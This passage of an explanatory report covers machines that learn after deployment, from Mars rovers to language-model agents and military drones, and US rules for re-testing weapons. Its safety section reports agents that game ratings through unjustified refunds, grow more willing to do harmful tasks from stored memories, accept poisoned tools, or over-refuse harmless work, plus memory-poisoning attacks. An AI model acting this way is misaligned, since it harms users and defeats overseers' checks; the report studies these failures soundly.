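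Engineers have also changed Curiosity often. In the first ten years of its mission, they sent it 13 hot patches, which are small corrections to a program that leave the rest in place. When the mechanism that pushed its drill forward broke down in 2016, they spent more than a year developing a way to push the drill with the robotic arm instead. The rover resumed drilling in 2018 with the mechanism still unrepaired. The engineers had found a different way to do the same task, much as Cully's robot found a different way to walk.

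Reprogramming was one of the main reasons these missions operated for so long. A mission that needed fewer changes might save labour, but these missions would probably have ended sooner if they could not have been reprogrammed.

People can also extend a rover's life by finding out how long its parts will last. Perseverance's designers planned for 20 kilometres of driving and tested its wheel motors to 40 kilometres. When NASA wanted the rover to work for another decade or more, engineers tested the motors to 150 kilometres and approved the rover for 100. They also found that its brakes were working much harder than expected, so they changed the commands at the start of each day's driving to reduce wear.

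### Learning on site

Learning on the spot could help a lander sample unfamiliar soil. Sand, gravel and crusted ice require different scooping movements, and the lander's designers may not know which it will encounter. In 2023 Yifan Zhu, Pranay Thangeda and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed a robot arm that adapts after very few attempts.

The robot photographs the ground with a camera that also measures depth, then predicts how much material each possible scoop would collect. It tries a promising scoop and measures the result. As in Cully's method, a Gaussian process then corrects the predictions for similar scoops, so after a poor scoop of gravel the robot may try smoother ground.

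It is hard to know which patches count as similar on a material the robot has never touched. A neural network learns this before deployment. If it trained only on the small errors the robot makes on familiar soils, it would be poorly prepared for the large ones the robot makes on strange soils. The researchers therefore divided their training soils into two groups that differed as much as possible, trained the predictor on one group, and collected its errors on the other. They then used these larger errors to teach the network to judge similarity.

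The team collected 6,700 scoops on varied materials. On materials outside the training set, the robot clearly outperformed methods that did not adapt, and also did better than other ways of learning from a few examples. The researchers later transferred the system to a more realistic lander testbed at JPL, where it again adapted to unfamiliar ground. Both trials were in laboratories on Earth and lasted only a few scoops at a time, so they are good evidence that the system adapts quickly but don't show whether it can keep learning for months.

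Some satellites have trained machine-learning models in orbit. In 2022 Georges Labrèche and colleagues at the European Space Agency described training simple models aboard OPS-SAT, a small satellite for testing new software, to recognise when sunlight might damage its camera. In 2023 Vít Růžička and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, reported training a cloud detector on a satellite belonging to D-Orbit, an Italian company. A large part of their model had been trained on the ground and stayed fixed. They trained only a small classifier in space, which took about one and a half seconds.

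These cases show that a satellite's computer can learn on board, but mistaking a cloud for a field only wastes an image. A rover that mistakes loose sand for firm ground can end its mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit became stuck in soft soil and never drove again. A Mars rover could learn about slippery ground by comparing its wheel movements with its progress, as the ANYmal robot learned about undergrowth. On Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater, its human drivers did this learning. After several drives failed on a slope that had looked easy but turned out to be loose, they found a rockier route with better grip.

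### Why mission teams limit on-board learning

A space agency usually has only one vehicle at each site, so the possible loss is large compared with the gain. Suppose on-board learning would raise a rover's scientific output by 10%, and the rover would change its own software 50 times. If any bad change would cost the whole remaining mission, learning is worthwhile only if the chance of surviving all 50 changes is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. The risk from each change must then be below

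1 − (1/1.1)^(1/50) ≈ 0.19%

Engineers would need about 1,570 successful tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low, by the same rule as for rescue robots. Parjan and Gaines's simulator runs six times faster than real time, so if each test covered one Martian day, a single copy would need about nine months to run them all. Many copies running in parallel could finish in days, but the tests would cover only the conditions that engineers had thought to simulate.

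Mission teams are cautious even about changes that people make. Perseverance has received two hot patches, or one every 30 months, while Curiosity has received one every 9.2 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to a requirement that Perseverance still work when a future lander comes to collect its samples. Owners may accept fewer changes of any kind as a machine becomes more valuable.

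The computers are another constraint. Radiation can damage chips or alter the contents of their memory, so spacecraft use hardened processors that are many years behind those in phones. Perseverance also carries a commercial phone-type chip that is more than 20 times as fast. The chip was originally for communicating with Ingenuity, and engineers now use it to find the rover's position. They noticed that identical inputs sometimes gave slightly different answers, and traced this to at least 46 faulty bits of memory that could change from 1 to 0 within seconds. They blocked off the faulty areas and now have the chip repeat each calculation until two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On the first full run in February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two matched.

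Faulty memory would be harder to handle in a model that was still learning. Engineers can check a fixed model by comparing it with the original, since any difference is an error. If a rover is supposed to change its own weights, a difference may be an error or something the rover has learned. The rover could record a checksum, a short number that reveals later changes, after each update, but this would not help if the memory had failed during the update.

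Engineers also need to reproduce faults on the ground. JPL keeps a nearly identical twin of Perseverance on Earth for testing, but testing can lag behind development even for software that does not learn. When the new driving software was ready, the twin could not drive because engineers had taken some of its wheel motors for the 150-kilometre test. Perseverance received the software on schedule, but with new features switched off until engineers could test them, and some were still untested months later.

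A rover that learned would gradually diverge from its twin. Sending its weights home would be manageable, since a network with a million four-byte weights takes up only 4 megabytes. But to find out why the weights had changed, engineers would also want the pictures and measurements the rover had learned from, and might have to repeat the training in the same order.

On Mars, a rover could often take the simpler option of proposing an update and using its old software until engineers approve the change, since they already send Perseverance new plans every day or every few days. The delay would usually matter little on a mission of many years, but it would matter much more for a lander that had to collect ice from Jupiter's moon Europa before its batteries ran out in a few weeks. The Illinois team designed its scooping method with such landers in mind. On-board learning may therefore be most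 useful on short missions to unfamiliar places, because on long missions people have time to do the learning themselves.

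## Language-model agents that rewrite their own memory and skills

Mission teams hesitate to let a rover change its own weights, but a machine can also learn while its weights stay fixed. A large language model is a neural network that engineers have trained on vast amounts of text. An agent built on one can use tools, such as a web browser or a robot's wheels, to carry out tasks. After each task the agent stores notes on what happened, and before the next one it adds the relevant notes to the model's input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

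y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of notes the agent retrieves for it, π is the model with its fixed weights and y is what the agent does. The same model can respond to the same task differently next month because M has changed.

The 2025 roadmap by Zheng and colleagues divides an agent's memory into four kinds. Working memory holds the current task, episodic memory holds past events, and semantic memory holds general facts. Parametric memory is the knowledge in the model's weights, so changing it means retraining. According to the roadmap, most earlier research on lifelong learning for language models trained them on new text without letting them act. An agent, by contrast, acts and gets feedback on its actions, which may be a number or a comment such as "Good job!".

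### One cycle in a robot

*Learning to Live* describes LIFE, a memory and tool-building system from the robot maker AgiBot. One cycle runs as follows:

1. A small model watches the robot's camera feed, one frame a second, and scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that something new has happened. An event begins when the score reaches 0.5 and ends when it falls below 0.3, so a brief dip to 0.4 does not split one event into two.
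2. A larger model describes the event. The software saves the description with the original images, the time and, where known, the robot's position.
3. When someone asks a question, the agent retrieves the relevant records. It can also go back to the images for details that the description left out.
4. If the agent's tools are not good enough, a coding agent, which can write programs, explores the stored images and works out a solution.
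5. The coding agent turns the solution into a general tool by removing anything that fits only this question. It then checks that the ordinary agent can use the tool.
6. The software adds the tool and its instructions to the agent's collection.

For example, a user supplied a photograph of a booth and asked how many similar booths the robot had seen. Searching the descriptions produced no reliable match, so the coding agent wrote a tool that searched by photograph. The tool at first counted some booths twice because the robot had passed them more than once. The coding agent changed the tool to merge sightings from the same place, and the ordinary agent could then find the two booths in a single step. As AgiBot describes the cycle, no person has to approve a new tool.

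The results for tool-building come from ReSight, an earlier system by the same team. The coding agent built tools for three tasks using recordings of patrols on the eighth floor of an office building. The researchers then froze the tools and ran six tasks five times each. The agent succeeded in all 30 runs with the new tools, compared with 12 without them. The three tasks that the coding agent had not worked on are a better test of reuse, and two of them used recordings from another floor on another day. Across these three tasks, successes rose from 9 to 15 out of 15 runs.

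A larger test used 597 questions about recordings that the coding agent had not seen. The success rate rose from 37.5% to 65.8%, and the text and image data the model processed per question fell from 128,800 tokens (the small units into which models divide their input) to 39,400. These counts exclude the tokens used to build the tools. If building them had taken 9 million tokens, the savings would have offset that after about 100 questions.

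In a test with 210 questions, the average error in locating objects fell from 33.1 to 24.7 metres with the new tools, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions dropped from 86.6% to 82.1%. The drop in accuracy may be due to chance, since the test was small, or it may mean that new skills can interfere with old ones even when the model's weights are fixed.

AgiBot tested LIFE on 24 hours of video that a robot recorded in an office building in October 2026. The software built its memory after the recording ended, keeping 1,296 images from it. The researchers asked six questions three times each, including who owned two cups and where the robot had last seen a jacket. LIFE scored 29.5 out of 30 and took an average of 81 seconds per answer. A coding agent with the same memory scored 28.5 and took 555 seconds, while one with the raw video scored 24 and took 962 seconds. Most of the gain in accuracy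 therefore came from the memory, and LIFE's tools made the answers much faster.

AgiBot wants a robot to know a building better on its hundredth day than on its first, but a replay of one day cannot test that. The robot also could not act on its answers and see the results. A coding agent did work that a programmer might otherwise have done, though AgiBot gives no figure for staff hours saved. The tests measured accuracy and cost, but did not measure whether a robot acts less safely as its memory and tools grow.

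### A strike planned by language models

Military vehicles have used language-model agents, but so far mainly in demonstrations. In exploration, the model that drafted two of Perseverance's routes used notes from years of driving, but people had selected those notes for it. None of the disaster robots described earlier used this kind of agent.

In February 2026 Scout AI (2026), a Californian start-up, released a video of its Fury software directing a ground vehicle and several drones. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, reports that the target was an unarmed truck. Together, the two accounts describe this sequence:

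1. A commander typed in an objective.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters wrote a plan and submitted it to the commander, who had to approve it before the mission began.
3. The large model delegated tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. These sent commands to the software that steered each machine.
4. The ground vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones. When one of them found the truck, the large model redirected the others.
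5. A drone flew into the truck and detonated an explosive charge. Fury then assessed the damage.

The company says a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", while Jacobs writes that the strike ran without human intervention in real time. Both can be true if the commander approved the plan but nobody separately approved the attack. Fury also changes its plans during a mission. The company does not say whether the commander must approve each change, or how precisely the original plan has to identify the target.

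There is no evidence that Fury learned anything between missions. According to NextGenDefense, it writes a report after each mission for commanders to review. Using old reports to write new plans would be memory-based change, but Scout AI does not claim that Fury does this. People run the retraining. The company's engineers review recordings of field tests, and in Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* its technology chief, Collin Otis, describes a development cycle of "data collection, training and testing". OODA Loop, summarising a visit by TechCrunch, reports that the company trains its models by driving all-terrain vehicles around a US military base.

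Fury might still reduce reprogramming in another way. The large model reads a vehicle's documentation and writes commands in the format the vehicle accepts, without changing its flight or driving software. Adding a new kind of drone might then require a manual and some tests instead of months of programming, although the company gives no figures. The company expected Fury to need at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Wired that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

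### Safety after an agent changes itself

The evidence on safety comes from software agents and simulations. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Workflow here means the order of steps in a task and the way several agents share the task. The table gives the results for memory and workflow. The "simple fix" was an extra instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

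| What changed | Agent | Measure | Before | After | With simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Coding agent | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Coding agent | Completed harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | Agents in sales, service, medicine and finance | Acted against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Group of coding agents | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
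| Workflow | Group of coding agents | Completed harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent had spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and stored the strategies it found useful. Afterwards it refused far fewer harmful requests. But it neither refused nor completed a quarter of the requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in actual harm.

The 71.8% figure needs more caution because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases in which past success pointed towards a bad decision. It shows that leading models often follow misleading memories, but it doesn't measure how often they would collect such memories in normal use.

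To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models that train on problems they generate themselves. All of them became less safe, and the decline was gradual in a run of 200 training steps. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent that operates a computer lost its habit of avoiding phishing websites, much as the networks in DARPA's programme forgot old skills.

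The tool tests had no comparison with an earlier version, so they measure how careless the agents were, not whether they had become more careless. Eight models each faced 25 cases in which they could create a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of them. When the researchers added one sentence telling that model to check each project's safety first, it rejected 69%. An agent that still accepts almost a third of malicious tools could not safely choose its own.

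In newer experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested memory alone by letting agents based on seven models collect memories only from harmless tasks, then giving them harmful tasks. Some of the tasks took place in a simulated household. The table shows the share of harmful household tasks that five of the agents carried out without memories, and the change in percentage points when they had memories.

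| Model | Share without memories | Change with memories | Change with equally long extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | +8.9 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | +7.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | +6.7 | +2.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | +2.6 | −2.6 |

Long inputs can make a model less reliable, so the researchers also tested replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length (last column). The rates stayed close to the original ones or fell below them, which suggests that the content of the memories, rather than their length, caused the rise.

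On web tasks, a fixed set of memories raised the rate from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude. Claude's six-point rise could be chance in a single test, but the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks tested with fixed memories. In longer runs, where the agents kept adding memories, safety had not recovered after 800 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist the effect better.

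### Why a harmful shortcut gets repeated

Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely too much on past success without checking whether it applies to the new case. Suppose a customer-service agent has given 20 refunds, all rated five stars, and 20 explanations, rated 3.8 on average. If it copies whatever scored best, it will offer everyone a refund. The ratings measure customer satisfaction, and the agent's memory doesn't record whether the company owed those customers a refund.

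This failure also occurred without hand-written memories, in a simulation of 100 rounds with customers. The agent behaved stably for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its safety score collapsed at round 60. A single incident led to this collapse, whereas changes to weights had caused a gradual decline. In a medical case, an agent whose past success came from reassuring patients advised someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

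Zhao and colleagues found a related cause that does not depend on misleading ratings. Notes from harmless tasks describe how to complete them, because stopping was never the right answer in those tasks. A note on lighting a stove helps the agent cook dinner, but it can also help the agent carry out a dangerous request. The agent acted unsafely more often when the researchers had it retrieve more notes at a time.

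Consistent with this explanation, the unsafe rate rose much less when the memory included cases in which the agent had refused harmful tasks. But the agent also began to refuse harmless tasks, so it completed fewer of them. A rescue robot whose agent had the same problem might refuse to enter a building that it could safely search.

Better-chosen memories may avoid this trade-off. *Membrane* (2026) describes a memory for a guard model, which checks requests before an agent acts on them. The memory pairs harmful examples with similar harmless ones so that the guard can compare them. In two tests it reduced false refusals by more than 40%, while the share of harmful requests blocked in one of them barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.7%. The researchers froze the memory for these tests, so the results show that a well-chosen memory can help, but not that it would stay well chosen through months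 of additions.

### Can people audit the memory?

Defenders of memory-based change can rightly reply that people can read a memory and correct individual entries. Shao and colleagues traced the sudden collapse to one refund by reading the agent's logs, and tracing a change in weights to a single training example is much harder. People can also restore an earlier copy of a memory, but engineers can restore an old file of weights just as easily.

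Nobody seems to have published a test of how well people can do this with a large memory. The indirect evidence is discouraging. In the household and web experiments, every note was harmless by itself, so a reviewer who checked the notes one at a time would have approved them all, and the agent would still have become less safe. The agent retrieved three notes for each step, and 1,000 notes can form about 166 million sets of three. Most of those sets would never occur, since the software retrieves notes that suit the task, but nobody could review even a small fraction of them.

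The size of the memory also makes it hard to review. LIFE kept 1,296 images from one day. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take 7.2 hours, so each robot would need a nearly full-time reviewer. Reviewing only the new tools and instructions would take much less time, and these probably affect behaviour more than images of ordinary objects such as cushions. The images also raise a privacy problem, because a memory that can be used to find a lost jacket also records which employees arrived and when.

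Deleting an entry may not undo its effects either, since the agent may already have copied its content into a summary or built a tool from it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other ways memories deteriorate. Repeated summarising removes detail, agents reinforce outdated procedures, and redundant records pile up. The paper proposes checking summaries against original records, screening entries before the agent stores them, recording each entry's source, and deleting entries that are no longer useful. LIFE already does some of this by linking its descriptions to the original images.

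Some entries in an agent's memory may come from an attacker. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites several studies of memory poisoning, including one on stealthy injection into personal assistants. A reviewer would have to look for entries written to seem ordinary, which is harder than looking for honest mistakes.

Testing an agent's behaviour is probably more reliable than reading its memory. An operator could run the agent on a fixed set of risky tasks before and after each update, and restore the last memory that passed. The set would have to be large, because distinguishing a rise from 17% to 23% from chance, at two standard errors, would take about 350 separate tasks before the update and as many after it. The customer-service simulation used ten test questions every ten rounds, which was enough to reveal a collapse but would have missed a rise of six percentage points.

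Freezing an agent's memory during a mission, as Scaleout freezes the weights of its drones' models, would not by itself make the agent safe. The web agents that became less safe with fixed memories had changed before the test began, so freezing their memories preserved the change.

### From software to vehicles

The household results show that the effect also occurs outside web pages and code. However, the simulated robot only chose actions such as opening or placing an object, and did not control a heavy machine. The tests also measured whether it obeyed harmful instructions, which is poorly suited to a military agent because its developers train it to carry out attacks. None of the experiments measured what would be the relevant failures for such an agent, which are choosing the wrong target, ignoring the rules of engagement or continuing when it should abort.

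The shortcut mechanism carries over more directly because it needs only a memory of past successes, a way to retrieve them and a model that follows examples. Suppose operators rate a rescue robot's searches by speed, and the robot once skips the last room, finishes early and gets a high rating. If it repeats the shortcut and one last room in 50 contains a survivor, it has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of skipping 20 last rooms without missing anyone. Its memory would then hold 20 fast, highly rated searches and no sign of the danger. If the robot does miss someone, the operators may never find out, whereas a refund is easy to notice in the accounts.

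Vehicles may also collect experience at very different speeds. At the pace of Murphy's disaster-response group, 50 missions would take almost 40 years, so people could study every note between missions. A fleet of battlefield drones with a shared memory could complete 50 missions in a morning, and a note about one misleading success could reach every drone before anyone reviewed it.

Run-time assurance would still work on a vehicle whose agent had drifted, as long as the agent could not change the monitor. But a monitor that only kept a drone above a minimum height would not detect that the agent had stopped taking a second look at its targets. Engineers would have to make that second look a condition for releasing a weapon. Fury leaves each vehicle's own control software unchanged, so a design like it could include such checks. As demonstrated, Fury kept no memory between missions, so the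 experiments on drift would apply to it only if its developers added one.

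## Rules for systems that change after approval

Even when engineers build checks into a weapon that learns, officials have to decide whether their approval is still valid after the weapon changes. Most approval rules assume that armed forces will use the same version that officials examined. The United States has some of the most detailed public rules for weapons that change after approval. The central document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09.

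The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A type of target, such as a model of tank, is too general to count as a specific group. ALMA, the loitering munition in the Swedish trial, would probably count as autonomous under the American definition, because it selected individual vehicles of a type that people had chosen. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles such as the Navy's mine-hunting drones.

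Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defences that an operator supervises, such as a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a base. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

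### Testing after approval

The directive also requires work after a weapon enters service:

1. The service that owns the weapon watches for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.
2. After any change to the weapon, testers check that its critical safety features still work.
3. They look for new "operating states" that the change has created.
4. They test how the weapon behaves in each new or revised state. If the ways it moves between states have changed, they may have to repeat the operational tests of the whole system.

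The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation largely decides how much of this testing a weapon gets. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office therefore has fewer people to track weapons that change often.

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which is hard to apply to a weapon that learns. Suppose a drone has three modes. The table shows which changes between modes are possible (1) and which are not (0).

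| From | To search | To track | To attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The directive calls such a table a state transition matrix. If an update lets the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the 0 in the top row becomes a 1, and the whole drone may need new tests. But if "state" means only the mode, the table stays the same even if a retrained classifier mistakes buses for tanks. If "state" includes the classifier's weights, every step of learning creates a new state, and a drone that learned on board would need new tests many times an hour.

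If a drone's classifier were retrained, testers would have to check the drone's safety features again, because the directive requires "appropriate" tests after any change. It does not specify how much testing is appropriate, so the requirement could mean anything from a few simulated flights to a year of trials.

A changed weapon needs a new senior review if it differs enough from the approved version to fall outside what the officials approved. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet. Whether a change needs a new review therefore depends largely on how broadly the officials worded their approval. If they approved a drone for attacking armoured vehicles in open country, its developers could probably retrain it without a new review to recognise tanks under metal sheds, but they would need one to add fuel lorries as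 targets.

The reference to countermeasures could lead to many reviews. In Ukraine, both armies keep changing their disguises and jamming. Under a strict reading, the same drone would go back to senior officials several times a year, each time for one review before development and another before use.

### Fast reprogramming as a safeguard

The directive treats fast reprogramming as a safeguard, whereas proponents of lifelong learning want machines that people seldom have to reprogram. Under the directive, testers must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Before a weapon enters service, the senior officials must also verify that tests have shown it "can be reprogrammed with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour.

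The two aims are compatible up to a point, because people reprogram systems for different reasons. The Navy retrains its recognition models mainly to keep up with new seabeds and mines, and a system that learned by itself might do some of this work. The senior officials' check is meant to correct dangerous behaviour, such as a drone that has started to mistake ambulances for troop carriers. Engineers could still be able to correct a weapon within a day even if it needed few routine updates.

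However, an army pays for the ability to correct a weapon quickly even when nobody uses it. Suppose learning reduces a weapon's updates from 12 a year to two. If engineers must still be able to deliver a correction within a week, the army has to keep developers, labellers and testers available all year. Five people on standby for 1,800 hours each spend a total of 9,000 hours, whether they make two updates or 12.

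Learning can also make a weapon harder to correct. If each drone in a fleet has learned from its own missions, engineers must correct many different models, and a correction that works in one may fail in another. A drone may forget the correction as it keeps learning, or learn the same mistake again from similar experience. Engineers would probably have to switch learning off to rely on the correction. The directive sets no time limit for reprogramming and does not require proof that a correction lasts.

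### The revision that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon had until early September to do so. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

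In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste, warned of risks to American and allied forces, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

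The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress was considering defence bills that would tell the Pentagon to update the directive. A House committee's version would leave more of the detail to the Pentagon than the Senate's.

That autumn's reports on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons mention no new version of the directive, which is only weak evidence that the 2023 text was still in force at the end of the year. Adding a few worked examples could improve that text by clarifying when retraining creates a new operating state or a substantially different algorithm.

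### Guidance for testers

In operational tests, users work with a system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, sets out how to run these tests for AI and autonomous systems. It took effect in December 2024 and requires testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to the data it encounters.

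Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and whether they do so during the tests. They must also identify how performance has changed since earlier tests. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. Testers must support methods for detecting changes in incoming data and for returning to an earlier version if the system performs badly.

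The manual also requires a set of test cases that developers never see. If they could see the cases, they could adjust the model until it passed, and the score would no longer predict how well the model works in service. The hidden set must include unfamiliar cases and should grow over time.

The manual also warns that training is partly random, so the same data can produce a different model each time. Engineers who want to undo an update therefore need a saved copy of the earlier model and can't rely on retraining to recreate it.

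But the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. That leaves out many of the systems most likely to change in complicated ways. Reinforcement learning produced the agents that flew the X-62A and several systems in DARPA's lifelong-learning programme, and Scout AI's Fury uses language models, a kind of generative AI. The manual does suit recognition models trained on labelled images. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing for an autonomous weapon that uses an excluded method, but the testers cannot take their procedures from this manual.

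The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on testing during design and development. It concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past" because developers will keep retraining AI-enabled systems, and that evaluators therefore need to draw conclusions that hold beyond the version they tested.

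The guidebook advises testers to check a learning system's worst performance as well as its average. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on every kind of vehicle, and buses make up 1% of the images. After an update, it gets every bus wrong but is 97% accurate on everything else. Its average accuracy has risen to 96%, but a drone that uses it may now attack buses. Run-time assurance can limit some of the damage, but testers then also have to verify that the monitor takes over at the right moment.

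The guidebook advises managers to keep and fund the test team, its tools and its facilities after an AI system enters service, because people may have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. In a conventional programme, managers can shrink or close the team at that point. The continued testing could reduce the promised savings in human labour. The guidebook gives no figures for the cost.

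Later releases of the guidebook are meant to cover reinforcement learning and generative AI more fully. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, a new Pentagon instruction has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. An agent like AgiBot's LIFE, which adds tools to its own collection without a person's approval, would seem to break this rule if the tools affected safety. But the instruction is for software developers, so it may not cover tools that an agent writes for itself during a mission.

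### How many tests an update needs

If officials want 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers need 2,995 independent trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, the same rule as for rescue robots). A single failure raises the number to about 4,740. At 20 trials a day, 2,995 would take 150 days. The trials also have to resemble real use, because 2,995 passes over the same parked tank would show very little about how often the drone makes mistakes in other conditions.

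Strictly, none of these trials apply to an updated model, because testers ran them on the old one. Repeating them after every weekly update would take about 156,000 trials a year. If 100 drones each learned something different on board, testing them all after one round of learning would take nearly 300,000. If an army could retrain its models in about six days, as the Navy can for its mine-hunters, it would have time for only 120 trials per cycle. Passing all 120 would show only that the drone failed less than about 2.5% of the time.

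Testers can keep some of the old evidence by measuring how often the two models disagree. Where the models give the same answer, the new one is wrong only if the old one was. All its other errors must come from cases where they disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

Testers can run the old and new models on the same recordings and measure how often they disagree, without knowing the correct answers. Suppose each model classifies objects as tanks or not tanks, and they disagree on 30 of 30,000 objects, or 0.1%. If the old model's error rate was at most 0.1%, the new one's is at most about 0.2%, ignoring sampling error. To find out which model did better on all 30,000 objects, people only need to label those 30. If the new model is right on 20 of them and the old model on the other 10, the update has removed 20 errors and added 10.

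This method works only for the conditions in the recordings. Developers often update a model because conditions have changed, and then the old error rate may no longer hold. Like the Navy's stored sonar recordings, old images cannot show whether the model recognises anything new. The method also suits recognition better than steering, because a drone that turns left instead of right sees different things from then on. Testers would need a simulator for that.

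Regression testing means rerunning old cases to see whether a change has damaged anything. Engineers should compare each new version with the one officials originally approved, as well as with the previous one. If they accept any version up to one percentage point worse than its predecessor, 12 updates could leave the model 12 points worse than the approved version.

Staged release provides evidence from actual use. Suppose a faulty update makes a drone fail on one mission in 100, and an army first installs it on 50 of its 1,000 drones. After each of the 50 has flown six missions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the expected number of failures is three. If all 1,000 drones had flown six missions with the update, the expected number would be 60.

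Staged release depends on someone noticing the failures, and the first sign of a software error could be an attack on civilians. Scaleout's shadow mode, in which a new model makes predictions without controlling anything, would be a safer first stage.

If the update is faulty, engineers can return to an earlier version. This rollback ends the error sooner, but the earlier version must still suit the conditions. For example, a model that cannot recognise the latest camouflage would replace one fault with another. A drone that had learned on board would also lose everything useful it had learned since engineers saved the earlier version. For an agent with memory, engineers would also have to restore its notes and tools.

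### Legal review of weapons that learn

A weapon can pass its tests and still be unlawful, so governments also have lawyers examine it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not define how much a weapon has to change before it counts as new. The United States is not a member, but Pentagon rules require legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications of autonomous weapons.

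The simplest solution is to bar weapons from learning during use, as Scaleout already does for engineering reasons. Lawyers can then review a fixed version, but the weapon cannot adapt during a mission.

In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, China listed "evolution", meaning learning that goes beyond human expectations, among five features of the autonomous weapons it was concerned about. But the definition appears to require all five, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so a weapon that learns but can be stopped would fall outside it.

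Governments could instead allow changes and repeat the legal review after each material one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, advised states in a 2006 guide to review weapons again after modifying them. Repeating the review suits human-run retraining, because lawyers can examine the new model before its release. But a drone that learns on board may attack someone using the changed model before any lawyer knows about the change.

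It is also unclear which changes to a learned model count as material. Adding lorries to the target list clearly does. If developers retrain a model to recognise tanks under sheds, the list stays the same, but the model may begin to mistake farm buildings for tanks. A lawyer would need the regression test results to know whether this had happened.

Lawyers could also approve a range of changes in advance. For example, they might let a drone improve its recognition of armoured vehicles as long as it stays inside a marked area, stops after two hours and makes no more than one attack. Engineers can enforce those three limits with simple, separately verified software, because a drone can track its position, the time and its number of attacks without using the learned model. They cannot enforce a restriction to armoured vehicles in the same way if the drone relies solely on the changing model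 to tell a tank from a tractor.

Advance approval looks sound for limits on place, time and number of attacks, but much weaker for what a drone may recognise as a target. It seems safer to keep the recognition model fixed during each mission and review material changes between missions.

France's defence ethics committee preferred a boundary of this kind, and in 2021 it opposed weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, particularly the rules for attacking targets. A declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is more permissive and accepts that some military systems will learn or update continuously. It is not legally binding, but it calls on states to use processes such as monitoring to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded, much as Directive 3000.09 requires.

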